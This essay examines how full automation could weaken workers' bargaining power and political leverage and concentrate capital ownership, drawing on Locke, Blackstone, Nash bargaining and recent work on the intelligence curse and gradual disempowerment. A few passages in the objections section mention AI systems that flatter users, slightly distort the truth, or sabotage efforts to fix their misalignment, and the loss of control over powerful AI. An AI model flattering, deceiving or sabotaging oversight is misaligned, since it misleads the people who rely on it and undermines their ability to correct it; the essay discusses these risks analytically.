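# How full automation of production could shift property claims and bargaining power

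## How property, labor and bargaining power are connected

For much of history, people came to own land, game and minerals by reaching them first and putting work into them. Many also gained a say in government, in part because rulers and employers needed their labor. Full automation is a hypothetical situation in which machines can do every production task, including physical work, as well as people and more cheaply. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have begun to ask who would own things then, and what people who own little could still bargain with.

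### What turns a claim into property

A property claim is an assertion of a right to a resource, and it becomes property when other people recognise or enforce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) illustrates this with Jennifer, who owns a steel factory and wants to close it. When her employees occupy the plant to keep it running, she calls the police, who evict them at public expense. Although the employees were present and did the work, and Jennifer needed to do neither, the factory is hers because the state enforces her claim rather than theirs.

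The factory owner's title gives her separate rights to use the factory, keep others out, let others in, and sell it or give it away. She keeps all of these rights when she leaves town, so she can be an absentee owner, someone who holds a resource without being present on it or working it. The best-known description of ownership is the English jurist William Blackstone's "sole and despotic dominion" (quoted in Waldron and Penner 2026, *Notes to Property and Ownership*). That phrase is too strong as a description of actual law. Zoning rules limit what owners can build, and in feudal England a landholder might owe the king soldiers, a duty that passed to whoever held the land next.

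Communities and courts have accepted property claims on four main grounds. Under first occupation, or first possession, a person can claim an unowned thing by taking control of it first, which is appealing because it displaces nobody. A person can also claim the thing through labor, by working on it. A state can grant a resource it controls, and an existing owner can transfer one by sale or inheritance.

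In practice the grounds overlap. A buyer's title is only as good as the seller's, so any chain of sales and bequests has to start with occupation, labor or a grant. In a note in *Blackstone on Property*, the nineteenth-century American editor George Sharswood wrote that a discoverer gains title for the nation and not personally, and that all private land titles come directly or indirectly from the sovereign. On that account, settlers who occupied and worked land got secure ownership only where a government chose to recognize their claims. Munzer (1998) reported in *Property* that few thinkers still defended first possession as a moral argument for ownership. The argument from labor has kept more supporters, most of whom start from John Locke.

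### Locke and Blackstone on how property begins

In *Two Treatises of Government Book II* (1689), Locke asks how one person can come to own a piece of the earth without everyone else's consent if God gave it to everyone in common. He argues that each person owns himself, and therefore his own labor. When he takes something out of its natural state, he mixes his labor with it. Nobody else has a right to that labor, so nobody else has a right to the thing. By this argument, someone who picks up acorns under an oak owns them from the moment he picks them up. Locke adds that if he had needed the consent of all mankind first, he would have starved.

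Locke said the argument holds at least where there is "enough, and as good, left in common for others". In the same chapter, *Of Property*, he also said a person may take only what he can use before it spoils. For land, that means only as much as he can cultivate and whose product he can use. If the grass on his enclosure rots, the ground counts as waste and someone else may take it. Gold rush miners later wrote similar rules for themselves.

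Neither limit does much to determine who can own what in a rich, crowded country. Gold does not rot, so once people use money, a farmer can sell his surplus and keep far more land than his household could use. Locke thought that people had tacitly agreed to unequal holdings when they agreed to value gold. He also accepted that in England nobody could enclose common land without the other commoners' consent, because the remaining land would not be as good for them as the whole had been. In Locke's account, property began with labor, and law and agreement settled it afterwards.

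In the chapter, Locke counts "the turfs my servant has cut" as his own property, along with the grass his horse has bitten and the ore he has dug himself. The servant who cut the turf has no claim to it. So even in the theory that ties ownership most closely to work, a person can gain property through the work of a servant or an animal. Locke was not writing about machines, but a machine's owner could use the example of the horse to claim what the machine produces.

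Locke also relied on the idea that labor accounts for nine-tenths of the value of useful things, and perhaps ninety-nine hundredths. This idea favored farmers over people who hunted or herded. Locke doubted that indigenous hunters owned the land they moved across, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, because he did not think being on land was enough to own it.

Edward Christian, another of Blackstone's editors, thought the argument circular. Working on a thing only changes its shape, he argued, so someone who already had a right to the material keeps it, and someone who had none does not gain one by altering it. This seems right as an objection to the metaphor of mixing labor with things. It does not refute the simpler argument that people who improve something have earned a reward, though that argument does not show that the reward has to be ownership.

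In his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765–1769), Blackstone wrote that in the earliest times the ground was common, and a person had a right to a spot only while he was using it. Nobody could justly drive him out of the shade where he was resting, but his right ended when he left. Blackstone called this "transient property".

Permanent property came with larger populations and with investment. Nobody would build a hut if a stranger could take it as soon as he walked out, or plough and sow a field if a neighbor could take the crop. The right to use a thing therefore became a right to own it, which lasted until the holder showed that he meant to abandon it. Sale followed, because people would pay for things that others no longer wanted. Inheritance, by contrast, was created by law to keep the peace. Blackstone held that by nature a man's ownership ends when he dies, and that his land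 should then go to the next occupant.

Blackstone's history of property is guesswork, put together from Genesis, Tacitus and European reports about American peoples. It is more useful for explaining why a property right might continue when the holder is away. For Blackstone, the reason was largely to protect the effort of people who build and sow. If machines did that work, there would be no toil to protect, but spending on the machines would still need protection, because nobody would pay for them if a stranger could take the crop.

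### Bargaining power over pay

Most people today own little of what they work with, and they live by selling their labor to someone who owns it. What they get in return depends on their bargaining power, the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose something without a deal.

Economists often model this with a rule that John Nash proposed in 1950. In the version that Kudoh (2025), in *Labor Economics B*, teaches, each side has a payoff it would get if talks failed, and the solution is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over those payoffs. Let *Y* be what worker and owner produce together, *a* what the worker could get elsewhere (the outside option), *b* what the owner would make without the worker, and *w* the wage. The worker gains *w* − *a* from a deal and the owner gains *Y* − *w* − *b*. The product of the gains is largest when they are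 equal, and solving for the wage gives

$$w = a + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(Y - b - a)$$

The worker gets what they could earn elsewhere plus half the surplus, which is joint output minus what the worker and the owner could each get alone. Suppose joint output is 100 and the worker could earn 10 elsewhere. The owner then acquires steadily better machines, which raise what the owner could make alone.

| Owner's income without the worker | Surplus from a deal | Wage | Owner keeps |
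|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 | 45 | 55 |
| 80 | 10 | 15 | 85 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 90 |

The worker is as productive in the last row as in the first, and joint output is still 100. Only the owner's alternative has changed. When the machines alone can make 90, hiring the worker adds 10, so the owner would pay at most 10, which is what the worker could earn elsewhere. If the machines alone can make more than 90, no wage is acceptable to both.

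The firm's alternative to hiring a worker can be a machine or another worker, and both enter the calculation in the same way. An exercise by Miklánek, in *Game Theory*, describes a worker who could earn €10 an hour elsewhere and would bring a firm €30. The firm could instead hire a weaker worker who brings in €15 and accepts €5, which leaves it €10. Under the formula, the first worker gets €15.

The equal split of the surplus is an assumption, but not an arbitrary one, since Nash and later Ariel Rubinstein reached it by different arguments, as Rasmusen (2020) notes in *Back to Bargaining Basics*. A tougher or more patient worker might get two-thirds of the surplus, which would make the wages in the example about 57, 17 and 10. In some other models, an outside option serves only as a floor. The two sides halve the whole output unless one of them would do better by leaving. These models give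 wages of 50, 20 and 10. The choice of model affects the wage considerably while the owner still needs the worker, but makes no difference in the last row.

The example overstates the worker's bargaining position by holding the outside option at 10 throughout. For most people, that option is a job with another employer, who can also buy machines and may then offer less.

### Political leverage

Political leverage is the ability to obtain rights or transfers from a state or an elite. A person can have it without having bargaining power over pay, and vice versa. For example, a foreign programmer may be able to demand a large salary without having a vote, while a pensioner can vote but has no employer to bargain with.

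Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, give two reasons why states and companies attend to ordinary people. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they can affect who stays in power, by voting or making a credible threat. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, instead distinguish deliberate steering, such as voting and boycotts, from the influence people have because economies and states cannot run without them.

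The channels of political leverage differ in how much they depend on work:

- A strike depends on it entirely. Strikers withdraw their labor, and the cost to the owner is the gap between *Y* and *b* in the formula, less the wages saved.
- Taxes on earnings give a government a reason to want productive, healthy and educated people. That reason weakens if the money comes from elsewhere. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average revenue of OECD states (mostly rich countries) in 2022, according to Drago and Laine, who expect that share to rise if AI replaces workers.
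- Military service matters while armies need soldiers, and a ruler with robotic forces would need fewer.
- The vote is a legal right and needs no job behind it. Whether it would keep its force if the other channels closed is in dispute.
- Presence on the ground gives some leverage to anyone who is hard to remove, as Jennifer's employees were until the police came. It depends less on the occupiers' skills than on who does the evicting.

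### Full automation and the views that follow from it

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, defines full automation as a world in which machines could supply every good or a close substitute for it, and in which capital (machines, buildings and other productive assets) is abundant. People might still have jobs in that world, even well-paid ones. Some goods do not fit this definition because buyers want a person to make them. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) gives the example of a concert, where human performers are part of what the audience pays for.

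No economy has fully automated production as of December 2026. General AI capabilities have been improving faster than before, which Tillman (2026) attributes mainly to models that use more computation on a problem before answering. In April 2025, Drago and Laine judged robotics to be further off than AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Trammell cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose pooled answers put the arrival of machines capable of all human work just after 2100, with a 25% chance by 2058. The same researchers might well give earlier dates now.

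There are three views of what would follow from full automation. Drago and Laine, like Kulveit and colleagues, expect people to lose leverage once nobody needs their work, and to lose public services and political rights as a result. Trammell expects ownership to concentrate, with nearly all income going to the owners of capital and the families that start richest and save most getting further ahead of everyone else. A third view is that claims can rest on law and custom rather than labor. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) observe that nearly every developed country already supports large groups whose labor it does not value highly, above all the elderly, and could continue to do so indefinitely. They also see why people might want a firmer guarantee.

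These views are partly compatible. Trammell predicts extreme concentration if governments do nothing, yet thinks voters could keep control of the state after their labor has lost most of its value. The sharpest disagreement is over whether people's political power depends on being needed for production, or whether the capacity to cause damage or a settled habit of obeying the law would also sustain it. Economists also disagree about whether owners' share of income would keep rising as machines multiply. Jennifer's title holds only as long as the police come when she calls, so if the police were machines, its security would depend heavily on who commanded them. Someone would also have to decide whether sending a machine to a resource that nobody owns yet counts as being there.

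## The view that people lose leverage when their work is not needed

Drago and Laine assume that governments and large companies look after ordinary people mainly because they benefit from it. To collect more tax, a government builds schools and roads, runs reliable courts, and pays for a safety net that makes starting a business less risky. Education and fair courts also help people make demands, and governments sometimes give in to demands that cost them money.

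Companies behave similarly when they need scarce skills. Silicon Valley firms have hired chefs and done their employees' laundry, which brings in no revenue but might keep a programmer from leaving for a competitor. Under Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse," if AI rather than people supplies the income, the reason to educate people, pay them and listen to them goes away.

They expect this to reach companies from the bottom up. Suppose an AI system does a junior analyst's work faster and better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the analyst costs. Most firms would first stop hiring juniors. Then, as later systems took on more senior work, they would use a recession or a bad quarter as the occasion for layoffs. Firms that held back would lose business to competitors that automated. Eventually only the executives might be left, and some boards might replace them too.

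Exceptional ability would not preserve people's leverage for long either. The best talent is hard to hire with money today because it is rare, outsiders struggle to recognize it, and talented people often care more about their own projects than about pay. With AI, anyone who could afford the computing power could run another copy of the best researcher. People with capital could then get results without recruiting anyone talented, so talented people without capital would have little to sell.

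A common reply is that people will always want humans to do some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine answer that parents may well prefer a human teacher, but this gives the government no financial reason to fund the school, because its revenue would come from taxes on AI companies. The government could give that money to its citizens, but the country might then fall behind rivals that spent theirs on more AI.

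The argument depends heavily on this last step, since a government with no rivals could ignore the incentive and lose little. Drago and Laine support the step with a model by McInnes and colleagues, in which a state can keep only the social arrangements that let it compete successfully with other states. A new technology can make a harsher society more competitive, even if it also makes kinder societies possible.

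### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine's main analogy is to rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing their people's work. Oil revenue doesn't depend on whether citizens can read, so the government needs to invest only enough to extract the oil and get it to port. Because citizens pay little tax, withholding it would put little pressure on the government.

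Some oil states, such as Norway and Oman, do not neglect their people. *Position* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for taxing AI, but badly overstates it by listing Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Drago and Laine are more careful, and describe how Oman's public services expanded rapidly under an autocrat.

They nevertheless expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the oil curse. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to prepare people for other work, whereas AI does not run out and keeps improving. An oil state also needs drillers, clerks and soldiers, but AI with capable robots could do those jobs.

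The analogy with oil states looks weaker when it comes to who buys the output. Oil states sell to foreigners, many of whom earned their money by working, and a world of automated economies would have no such customers. Drago and Laine reply that production does not have to serve ordinary consumers. States want territory and security, rich owners might want to colonize Mars, and companies can sell land, energy and computing to each other. This seems right, at least for owners whose projects are large enough that they would not need anyone else's spending.

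Some autocrats, including Oman's, built welfare states because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a government with advanced AI. A ruler who makes concessions under threat can return to repression later, and AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones would make the threat less credible.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and four co-authors, was released in January 2025 and published that July at the machine-learning conference ICML. It covers culture as well as the economy and the state, and describes how people could lose influence without any person or AI system trying to seize power. AI researchers normally use the word "alignment" for whether an AI system pursues what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues apply it to whole societies, and argue that societies stay roughly aligned with people partly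 because they need people to function.

An economy produces food and housing largely because workers spend their wages on them. A government that mistreats its clerks, soldiers and taxpayers risks losing their cooperation. Even cultures have had to keep people alive and productive, because a group whose beliefs prevented this would lose ground to its neighbors. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, criticizes much of the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper but thinks this point about culture is very good.

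Each kind of dependence would weaken as AI took over the work. People who lost their wages would direct less of the economy's spending. Politicians might still pass laws while AI systems advised them on which to pass, drafted the text and did much of the work of carrying them out. Officials might come to see human judgment as inefficient or a security risk. AI systems would also produce more of what people read and watch, and a movement hostile to human interests would no longer need its followers' work to survive.

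Losses in one area would speed up losses in the others. For example, automated companies with most of the revenue could pay for lobbying and media in favor of further automation. Voters who came to see automation as natural would ask for less protection from it, and the companies would grow faster. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible. By the time people wanted to reverse it, they might have neither the money nor the political influence to do so.

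*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) makes a similar argument from economics, but only about a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. Throughout history, owners of capital and workers have needed each other. If AI and humanoid robots ended that dependence, elites would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education and no incentive to support a basic income. Carvalho adds that the AI sector could then launch the equivalent of a national strike by cutting off a country's access to critical software, which would give AI suppliers the power to stop production that workers once had.

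The closest precedent Carvalho offers is the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism. The comparison is loose because colonizers often wanted indigenous people's labor and took it by force, and being needed gives people leverage only if they can refuse to work.

### Automated armies

A ruler who needs a mass army has a reason to keep ordinary people willing to fight. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, repeats a standard account in which armored horsemen favored autocracy and guns later made the number of fighters matter more. The essay adds that great powers' weapons have become so expensive that only governments with broad support can pay for enough of them.

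Automated weapons might remove both constraints. If machines made the weapons, a government could arm itself without popular support. Robot soldiers might follow orders that human soldiers would refuse, and it might become fairly cheap to find and kill dissenters. Rulers have long recruited police from a different ethnic group than the people being policed, so that the police feel less sympathy for those people. Autonomous weapons would give a ruler a large force with the same advantage, and it would be hard to bribe.

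Drago and Laine are unsure whether coups would become easier once ordinary soldiers' refusal to obey stopped mattering. Fewer people would have to go along with an order, but software could restrict who was able to give one.

One reader of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* objected that political rights came from large classes of skilled, fairly prosperous soldiers, not from masses of interchangeable peasants. On this view, people's future leverage depends largely on what wars require. If the decisive fighter is a young engineer with a cheap drone, governments will have to keep many such people loyal. If it is a company with a multibillion-dollar AI model, they will have to please only a few executives and engineers.

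### Owners who need nobody on the spot

The same reasoning seems to extend to property, although this is an inference, since none of these writers appears to take it that far. An owner who lived far from a mine or forest used to need people there to explore, work and guard it. Those people often knew the ground better than the owner, and replacing them took time and money. They could keep some of what they found, refuse to leave, or stake their own claim nearby. Owners and governments therefore sometimes did better by recognizing a claim than by fighting it, as in the California gold rush.

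If machines could survey, dig, haul, stand guard and repair one another, an absentee owner could work the site from another continent with nobody there. In the wage formula, *b* (the income the owner can make alone) would rise until no surplus was left to bargain over.

Workers would also lose the advantage of being on site, which the formula leaves out. They could not occupy the ground, and they would not be the first to notice gold in the next valley. Jennifer's employees were able to take over her steel factory because they were already inside, which they would not have been if machines had run it.

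This inference has limits. Being present and doing the work has never guaranteed a claim. Locke held that the turf a servant cut belonged to the master, so machines would partly be closing off an opportunity that many workers never had. Machines would also have to replace every worker to remove this leverage. If a remote mine still needs one local mechanic, the mechanic can ask for almost as much as it would cost the owner to wait for another. Full automation by definition leaves no such jobs, but there might be many in the years leading up to it.

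People would also still live in the surrounding country. In the discussion under *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, one reader supposed that whoever controlled the robots could use them to secure the mines needed to build more, and would not have to persuade the population of anything. Another replied that no number of robots could hold a mine against a truly hostile population without killing or displacing everyone. Otherwise, this reader argued, insurgents could deny access to most of an area's resources, and a settlement with them that looked like trade would be cheaper.

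A third reader pointed out that the two mostly agreed about how this works but disagreed about how far the attacker would go. People whose work is worthless might keep some leverage as neighbors, but only against an owner unwilling to kill them or drive them out.

### Objections to the reasoning

Davidson objects that the loss of wages would not by itself end human control. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems earned wages, competition between easily copied systems might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. The people with the money would still decide what the economy produced.

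Davidson also finds it hard to see how the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would lose power. They could ask truthful AI systems where events were heading, and they are few enough to coordinate. Davidson guesses that scenarios in which every human loses power, even though AI does what its developers intend, are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

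This is a good objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control. It does little to reassure people without capital, and Davidson accepts that markets and cultural change could disempower most of them without anyone planning it. The people at the top may also be less free than Davidson supposes. A government's AI systems might serve the institution rather than the president, and an executive who refused a profitable handover to AI could be replaced by someone who accepted it.

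Drago and Laine's argument depends heavily on AI doing what its owners want. A system that can do every job can presumably also design a weapon or break into a power grid, so losing control of it might be a more urgent danger than unemployment. Drago and Laine take that danger seriously, and the first part of their program is preventing AI catastrophes. If owners did lose control, ordinary people would not regain their leverage, and there might be no owner left to bargain with.

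Kulveit and colleagues' argument relies less on AI being obedient, since it also applies to systems that never seek power but flatter their users and slightly distort the truth. Davidson doubts that such partial misalignment would last, because people would put millions of fast AI systems to work on fixing it. Those systems would either make progress or, if badly misaligned, sabotage the effort. Davidson concedes that the problem might persist if people came to prefer an AI that did not tell them the truth.

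A much richer society could also afford to be generous. If machines made a country 50 times richer, giving everyone today's average income would take 2% of its output, which people with even mild goodwill might be willing to pay. Drago and Laine reply that greed and rivalry between states have no natural stopping point, and that people should worry about the long-run stability of any arrangement that leaves them without power. This is a reason to think such support would be insecure, but not that it would disappear. The 2% cost would matter a great deal only to a government whose rivals were close behind.

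Davidson asks why people could not deal with the problem as it emerged, since it would come on slowly and they would understand it better by then. One answer, from *Position*, is that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so. Most people would have more reason to resist as they became less able to. The best time for them to act would probably be while employers and tax offices still needed them, though the harm would be harder to see then.

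## The view that ownership will concentrate, and economists' objections

Davidson's reassurance that people would still own the capital in an automated economy leaves open which people. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and Patel predict that without heavy redistribution, very few people would eventually own it.

The argument goes back to the economist Thomas Piketty, who claimed in *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. The rich save more of their income than the poor and earn better returns, so their capital grows faster. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, when capital accumulation corrected itself, but is probably right about a future in which machines can do all the work.

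### Why saving has raised wages so far

When owners add machines faster than the workforce grows, each new machine adds less to output than the one before, just as a third hammer adds little to what one carpenter can build. The return on capital therefore falls. Wages rise, because each hour of work is more valuable when workers have more equipment.

Trammell and Patel compare this to a desert in which a few people own all the oases and sell water at a high price. Each owner can earn more by digging a new oasis, but if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls by a larger factor than the supply grows. The owners together then earn less than when they started, and the people who buy their water are better off.

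Economists call capital and labor gross complements when accumulating capital lowers capital's share of income, and gross substitutes when it raises that share. Robots that could do everything workers do would not need human labor to produce goods, so additional robots would remain useful even without more workers. Trammell and Patel therefore expect robot owners' share of income to rise toward 100%.

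### A formula for capital's share

The difference between the two cases comes down to the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how readily firms switch between capital and labor when their relative price changes. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. The usual way to study its effects is a production function in which the elasticity is constant:

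$$Y = \left[\,a K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-a) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labor, and *a* is a weight between 0 and 1. If firms pay for capital and labor according to what the last unit of each adds to output, capital's share of income is

$$s_K = \frac{a K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}}{a K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-a) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}}$$

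Adding capital shrinks capital's share when σ is below 1, because the exponent is negative, and raises it when σ is above 1. When σ is exactly 1, the share stays at *a* however much capital there is.

Suppose capital starts with a third of income, and then grows 100-fold while the number of workers stays the same.

| Elasticity | Output, relative to the start | Wage, relative to the start | Capital's share |
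|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 33% |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 83% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 34 | 1 | 98% |

In the top row, owners have 100 times as much capital but earn about 98% less from it in total, as happened to the oasis owners. With an elasticity of 2, workers' share drops from 67% to 17%, yet their pay quadruples. Workers are no better off only if capital substitutes perfectly for labor, because a worker is then always worth the same fixed quantity of machinery. So a collapse in labor's share would make workers poor relative to owners, but would not by itself make them poor in absolute terms.

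Most evidence suggests that the past belongs in the top half of the table. Trammell and Patel cite a 2019 review by Knoblach and colleagues, which covered 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and found that capital has not been highly substitutable for labor, at least in the US. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have also worked mainly on saving labor, which suggests that capital could not easily replace it. If robots were already as good as workers, a firm with 1,000 robots and 100 workers would gain ten times as much from making the robots 1% more efficient as from making the workers 1% more efficient.

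Piketty's main evidence that capital easily substitutes for labor comes from Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century. Both had less capital relative to output than before or since, and capital's share of income fell, when it should have risen if substitution were hard. Trammell and Patel reply that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They also cite Matthew Rognlie, who excluded housing, accounted for depreciation, and found that the amount of capital and its share moved in opposite directions. Their case against Piketty's account of the past looks convincing, but it isn't evidence against their own forecast, because how easily capital substitutes for labor depends on what machines can do.

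### Who owns the capital now

Inequality in an automated economy would depend first on who owns the capital when it begins. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for US wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for US income would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

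But people hold very different assets. The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. An ordinary house in Kansas City contributes nothing to building robots or running data centers. It also comes with little land, while the price of the median US house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

Company shares would probably gain far more, and the Gini coefficient for their ownership is well over 0.9. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded stock that households hold, and the poorer half own 1%. Barr (2026), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, a speech by a governor of the US Federal Reserve, describes a similar concentration of total wealth, with the poorer half of households holding less than 3% and the richest 0.1% holding 15%.

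Ownership of startups is even more concentrated, because most people cannot buy into them. Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell and Patel attribute this increase mainly to the growing importance of technology that outsiders find hard to value and that a firm would partly give away by describing. Small investors have to guess what such technology is worth, because they cannot pay for a private investigation as large investors can. Firms go public partly to reach more investors, so they would have little reason to do so if a few people had nearly all the money.

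### How fortunes would pull apart

If everyone saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, inequality would settle at a very high level. It would keep growing only if some people saved a larger fraction or earned a higher return than others.

Take two people with equal fortunes who both earn 20% a year, far more than investors can normally expect today. One reinvests everything. The other spends a quarter of the income, so that fortune grows by 15% a year. After 50 years the ratio between them is

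$$\left(\frac{1.20}{1.15}\right)^{50} \approx 8.4$$

and after a century it is about 70. If both saved everything but one earned 20% and the other 15%, the result would be the same. At a return of 5%, by contrast, the same difference in spending would make the thriftier person only 1.8 times as rich after 50 years. Much of the divergence therefore comes from high returns, and Trammell and Patel expect interest rates in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5%.

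Today, capital accumulation works against the biggest fortunes by lowering returns and raising wages. New companies do too, by taking business from old ones and making some founders and early employees rich. This second effect would also disappear if the entrepreneurs were AI systems that somebody already owned.

Attitudes to risk would also matter. Investors who took too little risk would fall behind, and those who took too much would go bust. One way to balance these dangers is the Kelly rule, which maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. Under simplified assumptions, people who roughly follow it eventually own almost everything.

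Inheritance would determine most of the rest. Today, young people save from their wages, and their savings add to the capital that makes the next generation's work more productive. Without significant wages, a child's prospects would depend on how much wealth the parents had per child and how much of it they passed on, and hardly at all on the child's knowledge or talent. Heirs have often spent their families' fortunes, and in an automated economy their descendants could never earn the money back. Trammell and Patel expect rich parents to guard against this with trusts that limit how quickly heirs can spend.

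Countries without much capital would be in a similar position. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because importing modern equipment makes their underused workers much more productive. If the equipment no longer needs workers, investors have no particular reason to send it there, and each country's income per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital it started with.

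Oil and minerals might help some developing countries, as in the Gulf states, where American firms are building data centers because of the energy. But natural resources earn only about 5% of world income. Foreigners also own much of the wealth located in these countries, including about half of South Africa's natural resources.

### Whether capital would take everything

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share considerably but doubts that the share would reach 100%. That would require either that capital and labor be perfect substitutes, with no task left in which people have a comparative advantage, or that capital keep growing relative to labor forever.

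Capital can grow forever only if the return on an extra machine always covers the value it loses through wear and obsolescence, plus what savers require for putting off consumption, which might be 3 to 5% a year. The faster AI improves, the sooner hardware becomes obsolete. If a machine loses 30% of its value each year and savers want 3%, an extra machine has to earn 33% a year, however many machines already exist. If the return ever falls short, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share of income at 70% or 80%.

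The production function above lends this some support. With an elasticity of 2 and a starting share of one third, the return on an extra machine never falls below a third of its initial level. If machines initially earned 15% before depreciation, that floor would be 5%, which would not cover both ordinary wear and the return savers want. Easy substitution is therefore not enough for Trammell and Patel's argument. The machines would also have to be very productive without people, as they would be if a robot factory could build a copy of itself in a year.

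Albrecht's point about obsolescence seems weaker. Suppose a $100,000 robot loses 30% of its value because an equally good one will cost $70,000 next year. Its owner loses $30,000, but the same savings will then buy 43% more robots. Machines can therefore lose value quickly because new ones are cheaper, while the total stock of machinery keeps growing.

In *Dos Capital*, a blog post about the debate, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that it makes little sense to ask how easily capital can replace labor in a scenario where it already has. This is a fair objection about full automation, but Albrecht is at least as interested in the decades before it, when people would still earn wages and, in Albrecht's view, a tax on capital would eventually reduce them.

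The forecast of concentrated ownership does not depend on capital's share of income rising from 80% to 100%. The richest tenth of American households own 93% of the stock that households hold. If capital took 80% of income and that tenth owned the same share of all capital, they would receive about three-quarters of the country's income, excluding their wages.

### Restrepo's model of work after full automation

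Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives a labor share of zero from only two assumptions, that AI could do any job given enough computing power ("compute") and that the supply of compute keeps growing. In physical jobs, the compute controls machines. Restrepo does not assume that machines actually do every job.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. Producing energy and advancing science are likely examples. Supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, can stay at a fixed level while everything else grows. The economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people could not keep up with a growing supply of compute. People may still do some supplementary work.

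In the simplest version, where all work is a bottleneck, long-run output is

$$Y = A\,(Q + H)$$

where *Q* is the compute available, *H* is the compute it would take to replicate everyone's work, and *A* is the output from each unit. People and computers no longer make each other more productive. Their contributions just add up. Labor's share is *H*/(*Q* + *H*), which shrinks toward zero as *Q* grows.

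Wages do not fall to zero, because a worker still saves an employer the cost of some compute, and that saving sets the wage. The last row of the bargaining example works similarly. Supplementary jobs pay less than the cost of the compute needed to automate them, because otherwise firms would automate them.

Restrepo's figures suggest that this could take a long time. He puts the human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and all the world's computers together at about 10²¹, so eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the computers' capacity. Labor's share would not collapse until computing capacity had grown enormously, unless AI could do the same work with far less computation than a brain uses. Restrepo cites an estimate that computing capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, at which point people's share would be negligible.

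The model also implies that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before. Some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce things the old way, and earn their old wages there, so in an efficient market they must earn at least that much outside it. Individual workers could still lose heavily. If a breakthrough lets AI do the last task that only people with a certain skill could do, their wage drops at once to the cost of the compute needed for that task.

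The no-AI zone would need land and energy, though, and would have to outbid automated firms for them. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails in that case, but thinks AI would also help expand the supply of both. That is more plausible for energy than for land, at least on Earth. A person whose wage bought more robots but less space and food might reasonably feel poorer.

### Whether people would still pay for people

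If machines made most things cheap but some important goods still needed human labor, people would spend a growing part of their budgets on those goods. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Trammell and Patel accept that labor's share of income could even rise in such a world, but they deny that the world would be fully automated.

Restrepo doubts that many services need a human. An AI therapist that was always available, never got tired and knew the patient perfectly might make up for any lack of human touch. Few parents would keep a sick child from a better doctor because it was a machine. In an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, Patel could not see why sports and restaurants would hold back the construction of a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure surrounding a star to collect its energy.

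These replies are more convincing for medicine than for concerts, where people want human performers. Patel's point is about growth, but a service can earn a lot of money without being essential to growth. If owners spent a tenth of their income on human performers, teachers and waiters, labor would get about a tenth of that income however large the economy became.

This would remove Restrepo's ceiling on wages, which assumes that enough compute can produce the same service. Trammell and Patel need a weaker assumption, that buyers do not shift their spending to the human version as machine-made goods become plentiful. Whether buyers would do so depends on the tastes of people far richer than anyone alive, and there is little evidence about that.

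### Whether competition would spread the gains

The owners of machines do not always get most of the benefit from them. Most of the growth that railroads made possible went to people who could ship goods cheaply, and relatively little went to the railroads' owners and engineers. If many firms owned equally good robots, competition might pass most of the benefit to their customers.

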